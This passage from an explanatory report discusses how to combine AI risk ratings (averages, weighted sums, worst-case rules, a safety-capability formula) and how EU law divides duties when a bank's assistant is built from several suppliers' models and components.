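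Suppose assessors rate the bank's assistant from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) and give it 4 for security, 2 for reliability, and 1 each for fairness and transparency.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | (4 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4 | 2.0 |
| Weighted sum, 70% for security and 10% for each of the others | 2.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Highest rating | 4 | 4 |

The same assistant is rated moderate, high or critical, depending on the rule used to combine its ratings. An assistant rated 2 on every dimension would also average 2.0, although it has no critical weakness. Averages and weighted sums also treat the steps between ordinal ratings as equal, which they may not be. Taking the highest rating avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the ratings.

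The main dispute is whether one unacceptable risk should decide the result for the whole system. The case for this is strongest when the harm falls on people who get nothing in return. If a bank's assistant leaks a customer's data, its excellent advice to others doesn't help that customer, but averaging the ratings would let the bank offset the leak against the advice. Averaging would also let a developer hide a serious weakness by including several dimensions on which good ratings are easy to get.

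The case against a rule that considers only the worst risk is that some risks can only fall if others rise. A more accurate model may reproduce real-world biases more strongly, or be harder to explain, so it can be impossible to bring every risk down to the same low level. The rule would then reject systems that do far more good than harm. EU law allows a medical device on the market if its benefits outweigh its risks. The Commission's draft of the AI Act instead aimed to make risks as low as possible, though the European Parliament later softened this.

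Using only the highest rating also ignores every other risk. A system with one critical risk gets the same result as a system with five, so a developer who removes four of the five does not improve the result.

The bank can reconcile the two positions. It can set limits that no benefit elsewhere can offset, such as a maximum yearly probability of a large leak, and reject any design that exceeds one. It can then choose the remaining design with the lowest total expected loss. People may still dispute which harms deserve such a limit, but this approach separates that moral question from the calculation of expected loss.

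The right weights also depend on how the system is used. Reliability matters more in a system that reads medical images than in one that recommends films. Schemes with a complete formula tend to apply it unchanged to every use, while schemes that take the use into account leave the weighting to the assessor, whose choice may be hard for others to reproduce. A regulator could fix the weights for each type of use, so that all banks, for example, would rate their payment assistants in the same way and have to justify any exception.

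None of these rules accounts for interactions, because each depends only on the separate ratings. The assessors can correct this by entering "fraudulent payment during a monitoring failure" as a risk of its own.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which presents a tool for collecting evidence under the EU Code, offers a rule that does combine two factors. It assumes that a harmful tendency matters more in a more capable model. With a safety score *s* and a capability score *c*, both out of 100, the result is

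score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

A higher score is better. The user sets the weight *w* between 0, where only safety counts, and 1, where only the lack of capability counts.

Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 65, and a weak model has 60 and 30. With a weight *w* of 0, the strong model leads by 90 to 60. With *w* = 0.5, the weak model leads by 65 to 56. The order changes at about *w* = 0.37. Treating capability and safety together is reasonable, but no test can establish the right weight, so anyone who reports such a score should show how the ranking changes with the weight.

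The tool also offers an average and a "worst-case" score for each group of test items. The worst-case score is the average of the model's lowest scores on each item under different conditions. If the lowest score is 100 on nine items and 0 on a tenth, the group's worst-case score is 90. This score is useful for finding answers that change with the conditions, but one unacceptable result does not determine the score for the whole group.

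### Systems with parts from several suppliers

Few organisations build every part of an AI system. The bank might use an assistant based on one company's model, a filter from a second company and a monitoring program from a third. If the filter and the monitoring program both run on the first company's model, the bank has the common cause from the fault tree without knowing it. Each supplier can test its product thoroughly and find that it fails 1% of the time, but none of those tests will show that the failures coincide.

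EU law divides the duties along similar lines. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model and the finished system are regulated separately. The model's provider has one set of duties, and the system's provider has another, which is much heavier if the system is high-risk. The organisation that uses the system has a third set. All three may be different companies.

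Neither the model's provider nor the bank has all the information needed for a joint assessment. The provider has never seen the bank's payment checks, and the bank may not know which model its filter runs on. The Act's detailed risk management duties do not apply to the bank's assistant, because it is not in the high-risk tier. EU financial law separately requires banks to examine how much they depend on their technology suppliers, but a shop that uses the same assistant to pay refunds would not have this duty.

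The technical standards meant to fill in the details of the Act were still unfinished in April 2026. The draft standard on risk management has organisations consider how autonomous and adaptable a system is. By early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and its help desk described its thinking on them as "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* also cites legal research finding that the Act assumes separate products, stable risks and fixed roles, and that systems which adapt and delegate tasks challenge all three assumptions.

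The general standards for risk management have organisations define the boundaries of the system at the start, as Ziosi and colleagues describe, but don't determine whether a particular interaction falls within them. If the bank draws the boundary around the assistant alone, it leaves out the monitoring program and the interaction between the two. A boundary around the assistant, its filter, the payment checks and the people who approve payments would include that interaction.

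*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that providers start by listing all of the agent's actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. For a joint assessment, the bank should also list which model and cloud service each part depends on, and require suppliers to announce any change. A supplier that moves its filter to a cheaper model could raise the shared fraction from 1% to 25%. If two checks each miss 1% of harmful emails, 13 times as many attacks would then get past both, even though neither check's own failure rate had changed.
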